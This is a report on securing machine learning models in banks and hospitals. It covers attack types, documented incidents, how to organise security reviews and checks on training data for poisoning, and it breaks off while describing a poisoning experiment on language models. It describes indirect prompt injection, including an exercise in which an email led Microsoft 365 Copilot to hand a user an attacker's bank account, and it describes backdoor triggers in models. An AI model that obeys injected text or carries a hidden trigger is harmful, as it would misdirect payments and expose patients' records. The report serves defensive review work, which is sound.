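# Securing Machine Learning Models from Training to Deployment in Finance and Healthcare

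## What a machine learning model consists of and why it is attacked

A machine learning model is a program whose behavior comes mostly from data. A developer picks a general form, such as a neural network, and a training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, until the outputs fit past examples. Banks use these models to score card payments for fraud and to decide on credit. Insurers use them to sort claims, and hospitals use them to read scans and rank patients by urgency.

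Security reviewers can't inspect a machine learning model the way they inspect ordinary code. If someone slips a line into a payments program that approves every transfer from one account, a colleague can find it by reading the code. In a model, the same rule can take the form of slight changes across millions of weights, which a reviewer can't detect by reading them. The reviewer therefore also has to ask where the weights came from and how the model behaves, and the answers are harder to trust than a line of code.

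Besides its weights, a model includes a description of its architecture, its configuration and the code that loads everything into memory. Any file that makes up part of a model is called a model artifact. A language model also has a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model processes, and often a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. Changing any of these files can change what the model does.

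### The model lifecycle

The model lifecycle runs from data collection through training, validation, release and use to retirement. *Towards Secure MLOps* (Patel, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) describes most of it as companies now practice it under the name MLOps, which means running model development as an automated production line. Teams gather and clean data, set up computing power and permissions, train and compare models, get the chosen one approved, deploy it and monitor it. They then return to earlier steps in response to what they find.

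| Stage | What happens | Files it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Teams gather records, remove errors and duplicates, and attach labels | Datasets, labels, cleaning code, provenance (the record of where data came from and what happened to it) |
| Training | An algorithm fits the weights, often starting from a downloaded model | Weights, configuration, tokenizer, training code, intermediate copies of the model |
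| Validation | Assessors measure whether the model performs as intended for its use | Test sets, results, reports |
| Release | An approved version enters the model registry, the internal store that feeds deployment | Packaged model, loading code, approval record |
| Use | The model processes live inputs while staff monitor it | Inputs, outputs, logs, and feedback that may become training data |
| Retirement | The operator withdraws the version | Archived weights, backups, old logs |

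Patel and colleagues end the model lifecycle at monitoring, but retirement also matters for security. A withdrawn model's weights still carry traces of the people in its training data, and an attacker can practice on a forgotten copy of last year's version. Patel and colleagues complain that most surveys treat the stages as independent, although early decisions shape later risk. Later stages also affect earlier ones when live outcomes feed back into training, because anyone who can influence today's inputs has some influence over next month's model.

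### What an attacker stands to gain

The most direct reason to attack a model is to change its decisions. A thief who can fool a model that approves payments can steal money. Tampering with a model that ranks patients can change who waits for care, and the harm to a patient may far exceed any profit to the attacker.

Models are also expensive to build and run, so a copy of one, or just access to one, is worth stealing. MITRE ATLAS (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE, describes criminals who used stolen credentials to reach language models hosted in the cloud and resold the access. Researchers at the security company Sysdig estimated the worst-case cost to the account holder at $46,000 a day for a single model.

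Attackers also target models for information about the people in their training data. In an attack called membership inference, an attacker queries a model and can sometimes determine whether a particular record was in that data. If the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

The final reason to attack a model is that its file can carry harmful code. Serialization means writing a model to a file so that it can be loaded again, and some file formats can run code when loaded. An attacker who gets a data scientist to open a malicious file in one of these formats can run a program inside a trusted network, and may have no interest in the model's predictions.

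### Three example systems

Three invented systems will make the attacks concrete.

A bank uses a fraud scorer, a model that gives every card payment a score from 0 to 1,000, and declines payments that score above a threshold. Each week the bank retrains the model on dispute outcomes, counting successfully disputed payments as fraud and undisputed ones as genuine.

The most obvious attackers are card thieves, who gain approved purchases. They can probe the threshold with small payments on stolen cards. A more patient group could open accounts, make payments in the pattern it plans to use later, and dispute none of them, so that the model learns during weekly retraining to treat the pattern as normal shopping. An employee in the disputes team could do similar damage by changing dispute outcomes. A dishonest merchant might even file false disputes against a rival, hoping the bank will start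 to decline the rival's customers.

A supplier builds an X-ray classifier by downloading a general image model from a public hub and adapting it to chest X-rays that radiologists have labelled. The supplier sells the classifier to hospitals, which use it to move scans with urgent findings to the top of the reading list.

The likelier attackers want money, data or the model itself, because a stranger's wrong diagnosis is worth little to a thief. Whoever published the base model could have hidden code in the file to steal patient records or demand ransom from companies that load it. A competitor could copy the finished product by querying it. Others might want the output to be wrong, such as a claimant who needs a false finding for an insurance case or an extortionist who threatens to scramble the reading list. These motives are guesses, and none of the cases later in this section supports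 them.

Staff at a hospital group use a language model assistant to summarize patient records and incoming letters. The assistant can also call internal tools to look up other records, draft messages and open payment requests. A bank could use the same system on customer files.

Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that the model will read, such as a patient's letter or a supplier's invoice, so that the model follows them instead of its operator's. The attacker doesn't need a login, only a way to get the text to the model. Through the model's tools, the attacker may then be able to obtain other patients' records or send a payment to the wrong account.

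### How NIST sorts attacks

The standard vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks on predictive and generative models. The current edition dates from March 2025. In June 2025, NIST posted a notice of an error on the first page of the attack index, so anyone who copies the index numbers into a list of controls should check them against the notice.

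Attacks on machine learning models are classified first by goal. An integrity violation makes the system produce outputs that suit the attacker. An availability breakdown denies other users timely and reliable service, and a privacy compromise leaks restricted information. NIST extends "privacy" to cover the model's own weights and design as well as personal data. Security staff more often use "confidentiality", which fits a stolen model better. Attacks on generative models can have a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker gets past the owner's restrictions on outputs.

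Stage and access complete the scheme. The table applies it to the example systems.

| Attack | Goal | Stage | What the attacker must control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning: adding or altering training data | Integrity or availability | Training | Some of the training data | Thieves leave their own test payments undisputed |
| Backdoor: hidden behavior that appears only with a chosen input pattern, the trigger | Integrity | Training, then use | Training data, weights or code, and later an input | The base model rates any scan with a certain small mark as normal |
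| Evasion: altering an input to get a wrong output | Integrity | Use | An input | A thief splits one large purchase into several ordinary ones |
| Model extraction: copying behavior or parameters | Confidentiality | Use | Queries | A rival rebuilds the X-ray classifier from its answers |
| Membership inference | Confidentiality | Use | Queries | An outsider learns that a patient's scan was in the training set |
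| Energy-latency attack: inputs that consume unusual computing effort | Availability | Use | Queries | Payments back up because the scorer answers late |
| Indirect prompt injection | Any of these | Use | A document the model reads | A letter redirects a payment request |

An attacker's knowledge of a system is separate from their control over it. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and works through the ordinary interface. White-box assumptions are rarely realistic, but testers use them to find the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues single out finance and healthcare for an intermediate case, in which the attacker knows which features the model uses. For example, a thief might work out that the fraud scorer uses the amount, the type of merchant and the time since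 the last purchase, without ever seeing the model's weights.

The fraud scorer also shows why an attacker's access needs to be checked separately for each system. Researchers often study "clean-label" poisoning, in which the attacker can insert training records but cannot choose their labels. That restriction gives the X-ray classifier some protection, because radiologists assign the labels. It offers little protection to the fraud scorer, because a criminal with accounts at the bank controls both the record and its label by making the payment and then deciding whether to dispute it.

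Attackers can also use one goal to achieve another. Researchers at Silent Break Security noticed that an email filter sold by Proofpoint left its scores in the message headers. According to MITRE ATLAS, they collected those scores, trained a copy of the filter, and used the copy to write malicious emails that the real filter let through. A bank might class such a leak as a minor confidentiality problem, but here it enabled evasion. The equivalent for the fraud scorer would be a decline message that reveals too much about the reasons for the decline.

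The taxonomy has two limits that a reviewer should take into account. First, it leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to ordinary cybersecurity, though these can have the same results as attacks on the model itself. Patel and colleagues cite research by IBM's X-Force group on commercial machine learning platforms, including Azure Machine Learning and Google's Vertex AI, where an attacker with valid credentials could poison training data and steal models. Second, Vassilev and colleagues point out that the widely used learning algorithms lack the security proofs that some cryptography has, and that engineers adopt many mitigations because they appear to work. Passing a test therefore shows only that a model withstood the attacks in that test.

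### Attacks, errors and drift

Vassilev and colleagues define attacks as deliberate interference and exclude flaws such as inaccuracy. An X-ray classifier that misses a fracture because its training set held few elderly patients has made an error. Drift is a change over time in a model's input data or performance, as when customers start paying by phone and the fraud scorer has seen few such payments. The definition of an attack is hard to apply because it depends on intent, which logs seldom record.

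Suppose a fraud scorer misses 80 of 1,000 known frauds in January and, after retraining, misses 120 of 1,000 new ones in April. The bank can test the April model on the January frauds if it has kept them out of all training since. If the model misses about 80 of them, it still detects the old frauds as well as before, and the fraud has changed. If it misses 130, something in the retraining has damaged it.

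That narrows the possible causes but does not identify which one is responsible. Fraud may have changed because shopping habits changed (drift) or because thieves found the detection threshold (evasion). Damage to the model may come from a badly labelled batch of data or from poisoning. A model with a backdoor would still pass this test, since January's cases are unlikely to contain the trigger.

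Distinguishing drift from data poisoning matters because their remedies conflict. The usual remedy for drift is to retrain on recent data, but if that data is poisoned, retraining completes the attack. A bank that retrains automatically every week has committed to retraining before knowing whether the data is poisoned.

Fraud makes attacks even harder to distinguish from drift, because criminals adapt to whatever stops them. A thief who switches from electronics to gift cards after a few declined purchases is responding to the model, perhaps without knowing that one exists. Whether to call this evasion or drift is partly a matter of taste. A sensible rule is to treat a change as a possible attack when someone could profit from it and had access to cause it, and to examine the data before retraining.

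### Real attacks and laboratory demonstrations

The public evidence needs sorting before it can show how often such attacks happen to banks and hospitals. MITRE ATLAS marks each case study as an incident or an exercise. Its *Updates* (2025) introduced a second scale, for techniques. "Feasible" means that a technique worked in research, "demonstrated" means that it worked in a red-team exercise (an authorized mock attack) or on a realistic system, and "realized" means that a threat actor used it in a real incident.

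The catalogue uses the label "incident" loosely. It lists as an incident a researcher's discovery of Clearview AI's source code, exposed through a misconfigured repository. It lists as an exercise Trend Micro researchers' discovery of more than 8,000 private software stores exposed on the internet, about 70% of which allowed outsiders to write to them. Researchers found a real exposure in both cases, so an accurate count of incidents requires reading the entries as well as the labels.

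Criminals who have made money by deceiving a model have usually targeted facial recognition. MITRE ATLAS records that two people in China hijacked the camera feed of a facial recognition check to enter the Shanghai tax office's system, then sent invoices through a shell company and collected $77 million in a scheme that began in 2018. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks for unemployment benefits in the United States in the second half of 2020, though the figure does not separate successful attempts from failed ones. They also report that, according to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man used wigs and fake driver's licenses to get through the same service in a $2.5 million fraud.

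A third MITRE ATLAS entry is more closely related to banking but is weaker evidence. Researchers at Cato Networks found ProKYC, a tool sold to criminals that makes false identity documents and deepfake selfie videos. Its buyers want to pass the "know your customer" checks that financial companies, particularly cryptocurrency exchanges, run before they open an account. The entry shows that a seller saw a market for the tool, but it doesn't identify any bank that lost money to it.

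None of these cases involves a fraud scorer or a credit model. The cases most similar to the fraud scorer come from email and malware filtering, where defenders also face financially motivated adversaries and keep updating their models. Attackers sent millions of emails to Google's Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter. Someone flooded VirusTotal, a shared malware-scanning service, with variants of one ransomware family until classifiers mislabelled it. Vassilev and colleagues observe that in these incidents, as with Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, the attackers relied on the model learning continuously from new input. The fraud scorer's weekly retraining gives attackers the same opportunity.

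Real evasion attacks also tend to be crude. Researchers examined 4,600 samples from the logs of a commercial phishing-page detector, all of which its image models had marked as uncertain, and found 100 that had been altered to evade detection. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images by hand, with no sign of the optimization methods common in the research literature. According to MITRE ATLAS, altered logos got past the component that compares a page with known brands, but other parts of the system flagged the pages. This is mildly encouraging for a bank that runs several checks side by side, and it suggests testing against simple manual edits before optimized attacks.

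Demonstrated attacks reach further into finance than the actual incidents do. In one exercise, a team at the identity company iProov used a virtual camera to feed a face-swapped video into a financial app's identity check, which accepted the false identity. SecurityBrief UK described this in December 2025 as a simulated onboarding session, so no account holder lost anything. The closest precedent for the assistant is an August 2024 exercise by researchers at the security company Zenity, who sent an email to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot. When the user later asked for a supplier's bank details, Copilot returned the attacker's account and cited the email as its source. The attacker needed only to get a message into the inbox, but the payment still depended on the user. In another exercise, Microsoft Research identified 54 Android apps, including financial services apps, whose built-in models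 were open to backdoor attacks.

The public evidence is weaker still for clinical models. Vassilev and colleagues discuss poisoning and privacy attacks on healthcare data as research, and their account of real-world evasion and poisoning includes no diagnostic model. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) cites laboratory papers on deceiving medical image analysis and on poisoning healthcare models. It also cites published flaws in ordinary device software, such as an endoscope and a telemetry protocol. A hospital can conclude that the attacks are technically possible and that the devices around a model have vulnerabilities, but it cannot estimate from this evidence how likely an attack on the X-ray classifier is.

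Research on confidentiality is in the same state. One of the papers behind *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examines attacks that try to rebuild patients' eye images from the updates hospitals exchange when they train a model together. The catalogues cover this kind of risk poorly. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) compared its own list of attacks with ATLAS and found several that ATLAS did not show, including attribute inference, which recovers a sensitive detail about a person in the training data, and property inference, which recovers facts about the training data as a whole.

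The AI Incident Database, a second, community-run collection, is of limited help in counting attacks. According to *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025), it covers biased data and safety-critical errors as well as attacks, so its totals do not measure attacks alone. It also overlaps with ATLAS, whose entries on Tay, ProKYC and the stolen cloud credentials all link to it, so adding the two totals would count those cases twice.

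The lack of recorded attacks has several possible causes. Banks have little reason to publish how a thief beat their fraud model, and a successful evasion looks in the logs like any other missed fraud. Hospitals may have no one looking for attacks. More cases may become public. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report more than 20 new case studies from a project whose contributors include JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Lloyds Banking Group and the hospital operator HCA Healthcare. They do not say which member contributed what, so the list is not evidence that any of these companies reported an attack on its own models.

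Until more cases appear, a reviewer has to rank threats partly by attackers' access and motive, and should note how strong the evidence is for each threat. The ATLAS grades are of limited help because a technique is graded "realized" if an attacker has used it anywhere. Techniques with that grade include acquiring public AI artifacts, which can be as simple as downloading a model. A bank that copies the grade into its threat list should also record the sector and target.

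## Setting up a security review that keeps pace with releases

In many organizations, nobody is responsible for ranking threats by the attacker's access and motive. Competent people usually run several checks on a model before it reaches production, but they are looking for mistakes or for attacks on ordinary software. An attack on the weights or the training data can get past all of these checks.

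### How an attack falls between teams

| Team | What it tests | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientists | Accuracy on examples kept out of training | A backdoor, because the examples lack the trigger |
| Validators | Whether the model suits its intended use | Poisoning that leaves overall performance intact |
| Application security | Code, servers and access rights | A harmful rule in the weights |
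| Procurement | The supplier's contracts and security certificates | Tampering with a base model before the supplier downloaded it |

Suppose a bank's fraud model has learned to treat card thieves' payment pattern as normal because the thieves left their test payments undisputed. The data scientists see the usual accuracy, because the pattern makes up a tiny share of all payments. The validators confirm that the model still separates fraud from genuine purchases. Application security finds no suspicious change because the code hasn't been tampered with, and procurement isn't involved because the bank built the model itself. Every team can approve the model in good faith even though it lets the thieves' purchases through.

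The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written for large US banks, describes validation as evaluating whether models perform as expected. A security review assesses what an attacker could do to or through the model. If the fraud scorer misses 2% of fraud, a validator decides whether that rate is acceptable, while a security reviewer checks whether a thief can control which fraud it misses.

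Model validators and security reviewers need each other's evidence. A validator's fixed test set gives the security reviewer a baseline for spotting sudden changes, and the validator can use the reviewer's findings about who controls the labels to judge how far to trust that test set. The two groups should still sign off separately, because a good validation report provides almost no evidence about tampering.

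Having a large team doesn't solve the problem on its own. Patel and colleagues list 19 roles that may contribute to a secure model pipeline, from data architect to AI ethicist, but only one has "security" in its title, and that role also covers compliance.

### How models reach production unreviewed

Patel and colleagues argue that companies under competitive pressure to deploy models quickly often give security too little attention. The shortcuts they take are fairly ordinary.

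Data scientists experiment in notebooks, documents that mix code, results and comments. When an experiment works, the quickest way to launch it is to run the notebook itself on a schedule. Its code then goes into production without the review that the company's other software gets, and so does any password or unvetted package in it. People also share notebooks, and attackers have hidden malicious scripts in some shared through Google Colab, a hosted notebook service.

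Automatic retraining can also leave the bank with an approval for a model it no longer runs. If the bank reviews the fraud scorer in January and keeps the approval on file all year, weekly retraining will have replaced the weights about 50 times by December.

Downloaded components can bypass procurement because nobody buys them. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined code that loads models with known vulnerabilities and found that developers often don't check where the models came from or verify the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Many developers rely on the default settings of their framework (the software library that builds and runs the model), and some turn off its safeguards.

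A business may need to use a model before its assessors have finished. The Federal Reserve accepts that this can happen with validation, and suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely in the meantime. If the security review is scheduled after validation, an urgent model goes into use before either is complete.

A temporary limit protects against an attacker only if it reduces what the attacker can gain. The bank could let an unreviewed fraud scorer decline extra payments but not approve any that the old model would decline. A thief then gains nothing by fooling the new model alone. A dishonest merchant could still trick the new model into declining a rival's payments, so the exception also needs an expiry date.

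### What surveys and interviews show

The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's science and technology department (DSIT) and the Home Office, has the best sample. It covered 2,112 randomly sampled businesses between August and December 2025. About 31% were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of these, 24% had security practices for managing AI risks, 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no such plans.

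These figures are only a rough guide for banks and hospitals. About a fifth of the businesses asked about AI security were still considering AI, so they had nothing to secure yet. The question covered office chatbots as well as credit models. The survey also excludes public bodies outside education, which leaves out National Health Service hospitals.

In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, 64% of organizations reported assessing the security of their AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier. Of all organizations, 40% reviewed their tools periodically before deployment, 24% assessed them once, and roughly a third had no process.

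The World Economic Forum drew these answers from 804 qualified respondents in 92 countries, 316 of them chief information security officers (CISOs). These respondents probably work at organizations that take security more seriously than most. The rise is also hard to interpret, because the sample for the Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) had only 321 people, and some of the apparent progress may come from surveying different people.

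Neither survey shows whether anyone examined training data or model weights. A firm could truthfully report that it assesses AI security if it had only sent its chatbot supplier a questionnaire.

The evidence on hospitals has a more basic gap. According to *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, 61% of 2,425 US hospitals using predictive models evaluated their accuracy locally and 44% assessed them for bias. Well-resourced hospitals did so more often. In the survey behind *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, researchers counted three kinds of local evaluation: accuracy, bias and monitoring after launch. A hospital could do all three without checking who could tamper with a model.

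Vendor surveys need more caution, since the vendor often sells the remedy. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?* cites figures IBM published in 2025, in which 13% of organizations reported AI-related breaches and 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. The article gives no sample size. Readers also can't tell whether the controls made any difference without knowing how many of the organizations that had no breach lacked them too.

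Smaller studies help explain why the gap persists. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, recruiting them through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a university alumni board. Concern about attacks on models was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning.

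That fits with data scientists testing accuracy and leaving the rest to others, but the evidence is weak. The two tests for security background gave p-values of 0.017 and 0.035, and the two for machine learning gave 0.101 and 0.056. The usual cutoff is 0.05, and with 12 people, one different answer could move a result across it. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) similarly concludes from several earlier studies that practitioners' awareness of machine learning security is generally low and that universities teach little about it.

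Practitioners may also trust the tools too much. For *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) recruited people through social media and direct contact without telling them that the study was about security. Of the 53 who had loaded or shared models, 39 said they would feel more comfortable using a hub that scans its files. The number worried about a file running hostile code fell from 44 to 8 when the code included a setting called "safe mode".

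Suppliers add further uncertainty. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) reports that some of its 15 industry participants could not assure clients that their AI systems were secure because they had no assurance about their own vendors. In the British survey, 48% of large businesses had reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers and 24% had looked further down the chain. A review doesn't always change the decision to adopt a product. One medium-sized business told the interviewers that it had pointed out during installation that its new customer database lacked multi-factor authentication, but adopted the product anyway.

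### Building the inventory

A security review has to start with an inventory of what there is to review. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) counts models, datasets and development platforms as part of the supply chain along with ordinary software, and the inventory needs to cover all of these. For each model and dataset, it should record the version and the source.

The fraud scorer's entry should therefore list the current weights, the training code and its libraries, and the payment and dispute records, along with who can change each of them. The most useful fact to include about the dispute data is that customers and the disputes team both create the labels. The entry should also list the systems that act on the score, because they determine how much harm a wrong score can do.

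Many organizations will start with very little in place. DSIT and the Home Office found that 29% of UK businesses, and 70% of large ones, had a list of critical assets of any kind.

Asking teams to fill in a form finds only the models they are willing to declare. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) draws on interviews with 27 senior leaders in Australian communications, energy and water organizations, conducted between December 2025 and April 2026. It treats staff use of unapproved AI as a failure of governance and assurance as well as individual misbehavior. None of the organizations was a bank or hospital, but banks and hospitals surely have the same problem. A reviewer can look for undeclared models in cloud bills, scheduled notebooks, network traffic to model hubs and expense claims for AI subscriptions.

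### Tiering by harm and exposure

The inventory will be too long to give every model the same scrutiny. Reviewers can rank each model by the worst harm an attacker could cause by controlling its output, and by how many outsiders or loosely supervised insiders can influence its data, files or inputs.

| Invented example | Possible harm | Exposure | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud scorer | Large thefts | High: customers supply inputs and labels | Top |
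| X-ray classifier | Delayed treatment | Moderate: a stranger published the base model | Top |
| Hospital assistant | Leaked records, false payments | High: anyone can send a letter | Top |
| Product recommender on a bank's website | Poor suggestions | High: any visitor can click | Middle |
| Forecast of cash needed at branches | A branch runs short of notes | Low: internal records only | Bottom |

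Multiplying a harm score by an exposure score could push the X-ray classifier down the list. A model that could cause severe harm should be in the top tier whatever its exposure, because the exposure estimate is less reliable than the harm estimate. A hospital that has never looked for attacks on its models can't be confident that few people could mount one.

Banks also have to be careful with the word "exposure", which the Federal Reserve uses for the importance of a model's output to business decisions. A bank can measure this by portfolio size, but a model that handles a small portfolio may rank low on that measure and still accept inputs from anyone on the internet.

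The tier should determine the depth of the review, but every model should get basic file checks. A malicious file can run code inside the bank whether it is for the cash forecast or the fraud scorer.

### Writing the threat model and naming an owner

A threat model is a written account of what attackers might want from a system, how they could get it and what defenses are in place. It has to cover the whole route by which data and files reach the model. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* notes that researchers concentrate on securing models, but in practice a model is one part of a larger system. A threat model copied from the research literature may therefore leave out other parts of that system, such as the disputes team.

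A hypothetical entry for the fraud scorer could read as follows. Card thieves want the model to approve future purchases. They need accounts at the bank and several weeks to plant false labels by leaving their own payments undisputed. The bank's only current defence is a limit on how many accounts one person can open. No public case shows a bank losing money this way, but attackers have tried to retrain Gmail's spam filter in a similar way. The bank decides to exclude payments from accounts less than 90 days old from training, and the head of card fraud takes responsibility for the change.

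The entry for each threat should end with a decision to fix the weakness, monitor it or accept it, and should name the person responsible for that decision. This makes the entry useful, because a rating such as "risk: medium" doesn't commit anyone to a course of action.

The model also needs one owner who can stop a release and who answers for accepted risks. The data scientist who built it is a poor choice if their bonus depends on the launch. For the fraud scorer, the head of card fraud is a better choice, with a security reviewer to advise and object in writing. A hospital that buys the X-ray classifier still needs its own owner, even though the supplier controls the weights, because only the hospital can decide to stop using it.

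*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* describes three types of AI governance found through interviews at academic medical centers: "well-defined", "emerging" and "interpersonal". Informal oversight that depends on personal relationships may lapse when the person responsible leaves. Recording each owner's name in the inventory at least makes it possible to see that the role is vacant.

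### Deciding which changes reopen the review

Reopening the security review for every change would make weekly retraining impossible, but the first approval shouldn't cover every later version of the model. The model's owner and the reviewer should therefore agree in advance which changes need only automated checks. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, can similarly approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes.

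| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| Scheduled retraining with the same code and data sources, and results within agreed limits | Automated checks only |
| A new data source, or new people able to change labels | Review the data's origin and who controls it |
| A new base model, file format or loading library | Review the files and their source |
| A new use, a new tool or wider permissions | Revise the whole threat model |
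| A change to the automated checks or their limits | Review by someone outside the model's team |
| An incident, or a newly published attack that fits the system | Revisit the affected threats |

Model teams will probably resist the rule about automated checks most, since it slows down small adjustments. The rule matters because anyone who can loosen a limit can get a bad model past the checks without changing the model itself.

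Some changes affect security without altering any of the model's files. For example, if the bank starts telling customers why their payments were declined, the reasons can help thieves get past the fraud scorer. A check on the files can't find such changes, so the team making them has to tell the owner.

### How many reviewers it takes

A hypothetical bank that retrains 40 models every week has 40 × 52 = 2,080 releases a year. If each manual review takes two person-days, reviewing them all takes 4,160 person-days. If each reviewer works 220 days a year, the bank needs about 19 reviewers. Few banks will hire that many people to review models when most of them have changed little.

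If automated checks examine every release and refer 5% to people, that leaves 104 reviews, or 208 person-days, which is work for about one reviewer. Patel and colleagues describe a similar combination of automated evaluation and manual review as the normal gate before production.

The saving depends heavily on the 5%, which is an assumption. Digregorio and colleagues found that model scanners flagged harmless files merely because they contained a type of layer that can carry custom code. If eight of the bank's 40 models used such a layer, a scanner could refer all eight every week. Those 416 reviews a year would occupy nearly four reviewers, and the bank would soon be tempted to switch the warning off. A better remedy is to review the custom code once, record its hash and refer the model again only if the code changes.

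Referrals may also arrive in bunches. If someone finds a serious flaw in a library that all 40 models use, the reviews alone would take 80 person-days. A single reviewer would need 16 working weeks, during which the bank would either stop retraining or release unreviewed models. A workload of 208 days out of 220 also leaves little time for reviewing new models or maintaining the checks.

### What the automated checks could miss

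No person examines the other 95%, or 1,976 releases a year. The bank has to ask what a bad release among them would look like.

An automated check may pass a release that it couldn't read. With permission from Hugging Face, a large public model hub, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded files that exploited flaws they had discovered. Two malicious files in a format called Skops received the overall label "Safe", although none of the hub's scanners supported that format. One scanner had returned "No issue" and another "not a model". An automated gate should therefore have a separate result for "not checked" and send those releases to a person.

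The checks might also examine the wrong thing. Help Net Security's *A CISO's guide to securing AI models* uses a bank's fraud model to illustrate pre-release checks, such as documenting its dependencies, confirming that it complies with regulations and signing it digitally. These are worth doing, but a fraud model trained on thieves' false labels would pass them all. The signature, for example, shows only that the file hasn't changed since someone signed it.

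Gradual change is harder to catch. Suppose the bank blocks any version that misses over half a percentage point more fraud than the previous one. Poisoning that adds a tenth of a point each week would never exceed that limit, yet after 26 weeks the model would miss 2.6 points more fraud. If the bank instead compared each release with the last version a person reviewed, it would block the release in the sixth week. This works only if the damage shows up in the average. The thieves' narrow pattern may not, so the bank also needs separate results for groups such as new accounts or particular types of merchant.

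An attacker who knows how the checks select releases for review will try to make a bad release look ordinary. Reviewing a random sample of the unreferred releases partly addresses this. A 1% sample would add about 20 reviews, or 40 person-days, but would have only a 1% chance of including any particular bad release. If all 20 reviews found nothing, the bank could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 14% of the unreferred releases had a problem that a reviewer could find.

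Reviewing each model once a year is probably a better use of the time. At five person-days per model, the bank's 40 models would take 200 person-days. The reviewer could look at a year of changes together, including who gained access to the data and whether the threat model still describes the system. Adding the 208 person-days for referred releases brings the total to 408, so the bank should budget for two reviewers.

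## Checking training data for tampering

An attacker who poisons training data doesn't need access to the model, because the bank or hospital builds the attacker's change into the weights when it trains on the altered data. Checks therefore have to begin with the data, and each catches only some kinds of poisoning.

### How poisoned records change a model

Training searches for the weights that give the smallest total error on the training data, a quantity called the training loss. By adding records, an attacker changes which weights have the smallest loss. The attack is therefore one optimization problem with another inside it:

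- The attacker chooses the poisoned records P that minimize A(w*).
- Training finds w*, the weights w that minimize L(w, C + P).

C is the clean data, L is the training loss, and A measures how far the finished model falls short of what the attacker wants. For a ring of card thieves, A might be the average fraud score the model gives the ring's planned purchases. The ring can create only a limited number of records, and it wants the model to stay accurate on other payments so that nobody investigates.

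The bank does its half of the calculation correctly. A better training algorithm may not help, since it may also fit the poisoned records more closely.

Finding the best possible P would take a great deal of computation, because the attacker would have to retrain the model for every set of records considered. A ring can skip the calculation and leave test payments undisputed, as in the earlier examples.

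### Wrong labels, correct labels and triggers

The simplest way to poison training data is to mislabel records. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) flipped labels in a dataset of handwritten digits. With 20% of the labels wrong, logistic regression, a simple linear model, lost about 7 percentage points of accuracy. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, lost less than one point.

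*SoK* (2024) ran a similar test on MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records. With 10% of labels flipped at random, five of six disease-risk models barely changed. The accuracy of one model, a support vector machine, fell from 88.5% with 10% of labels flipped to 11.5% with half flipped. These figures add up to 100%, which would happen if the model put nearly every patient in one class at the 10% rate and nearly every patient in the other at the 50% rate. If so, its steady accuracy at lower rates doesn't show that it can withstand tampering, because a model that ignored the records could have scored the same.

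Random flips are also a poor imitation of an attacker, who would choose which labels to change.

Poisoned examples can also have correct labels. An attacker might alter an X-ray so slightly that a radiologist still labels it correctly, while the model learns a false association from the alteration. In the fraud example, the ring can spend its own money from its own accounts, and because nobody loses anything, "genuine" is the correct label. An investigator could correct the label on a stolen-card payment that the card's owner hadn't noticed, but would find no wrong label on the ring's own payments.

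*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares label flipping with backdoor poisoning on data in rows and columns, the form in which banks hold payments. Label flipping marks malicious rows as benign, and the paper measures the resulting loss of overall accuracy. Backdoor poisoning also adds a trigger by changing the values in chosen columns, and the paper measures how many malicious rows with that trigger the model accepts as benign. The strongest trigger sets the values to 10 standard deviations above average, which a simple range check would catch, while the weakest shifts them by only a quarter of a standard deviation.

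Tabular foundation models read labelled example rows each time they make a prediction, so poisoned rows can take effect without retraining. A bank that uses one should check the example rows the same way it checks training data, and treat a change to them as a new release. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) adds wrongly labelled copies of one row, then repeats the test with correctly labelled copies to separate the effect of the label from that of repetition. A bank could use the same control in its own tests.

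### Two experiments with small amounts of poison

In the largest experiment on poisoned language models up to 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained the larger models on more text, as is standard practice, so the largest had over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

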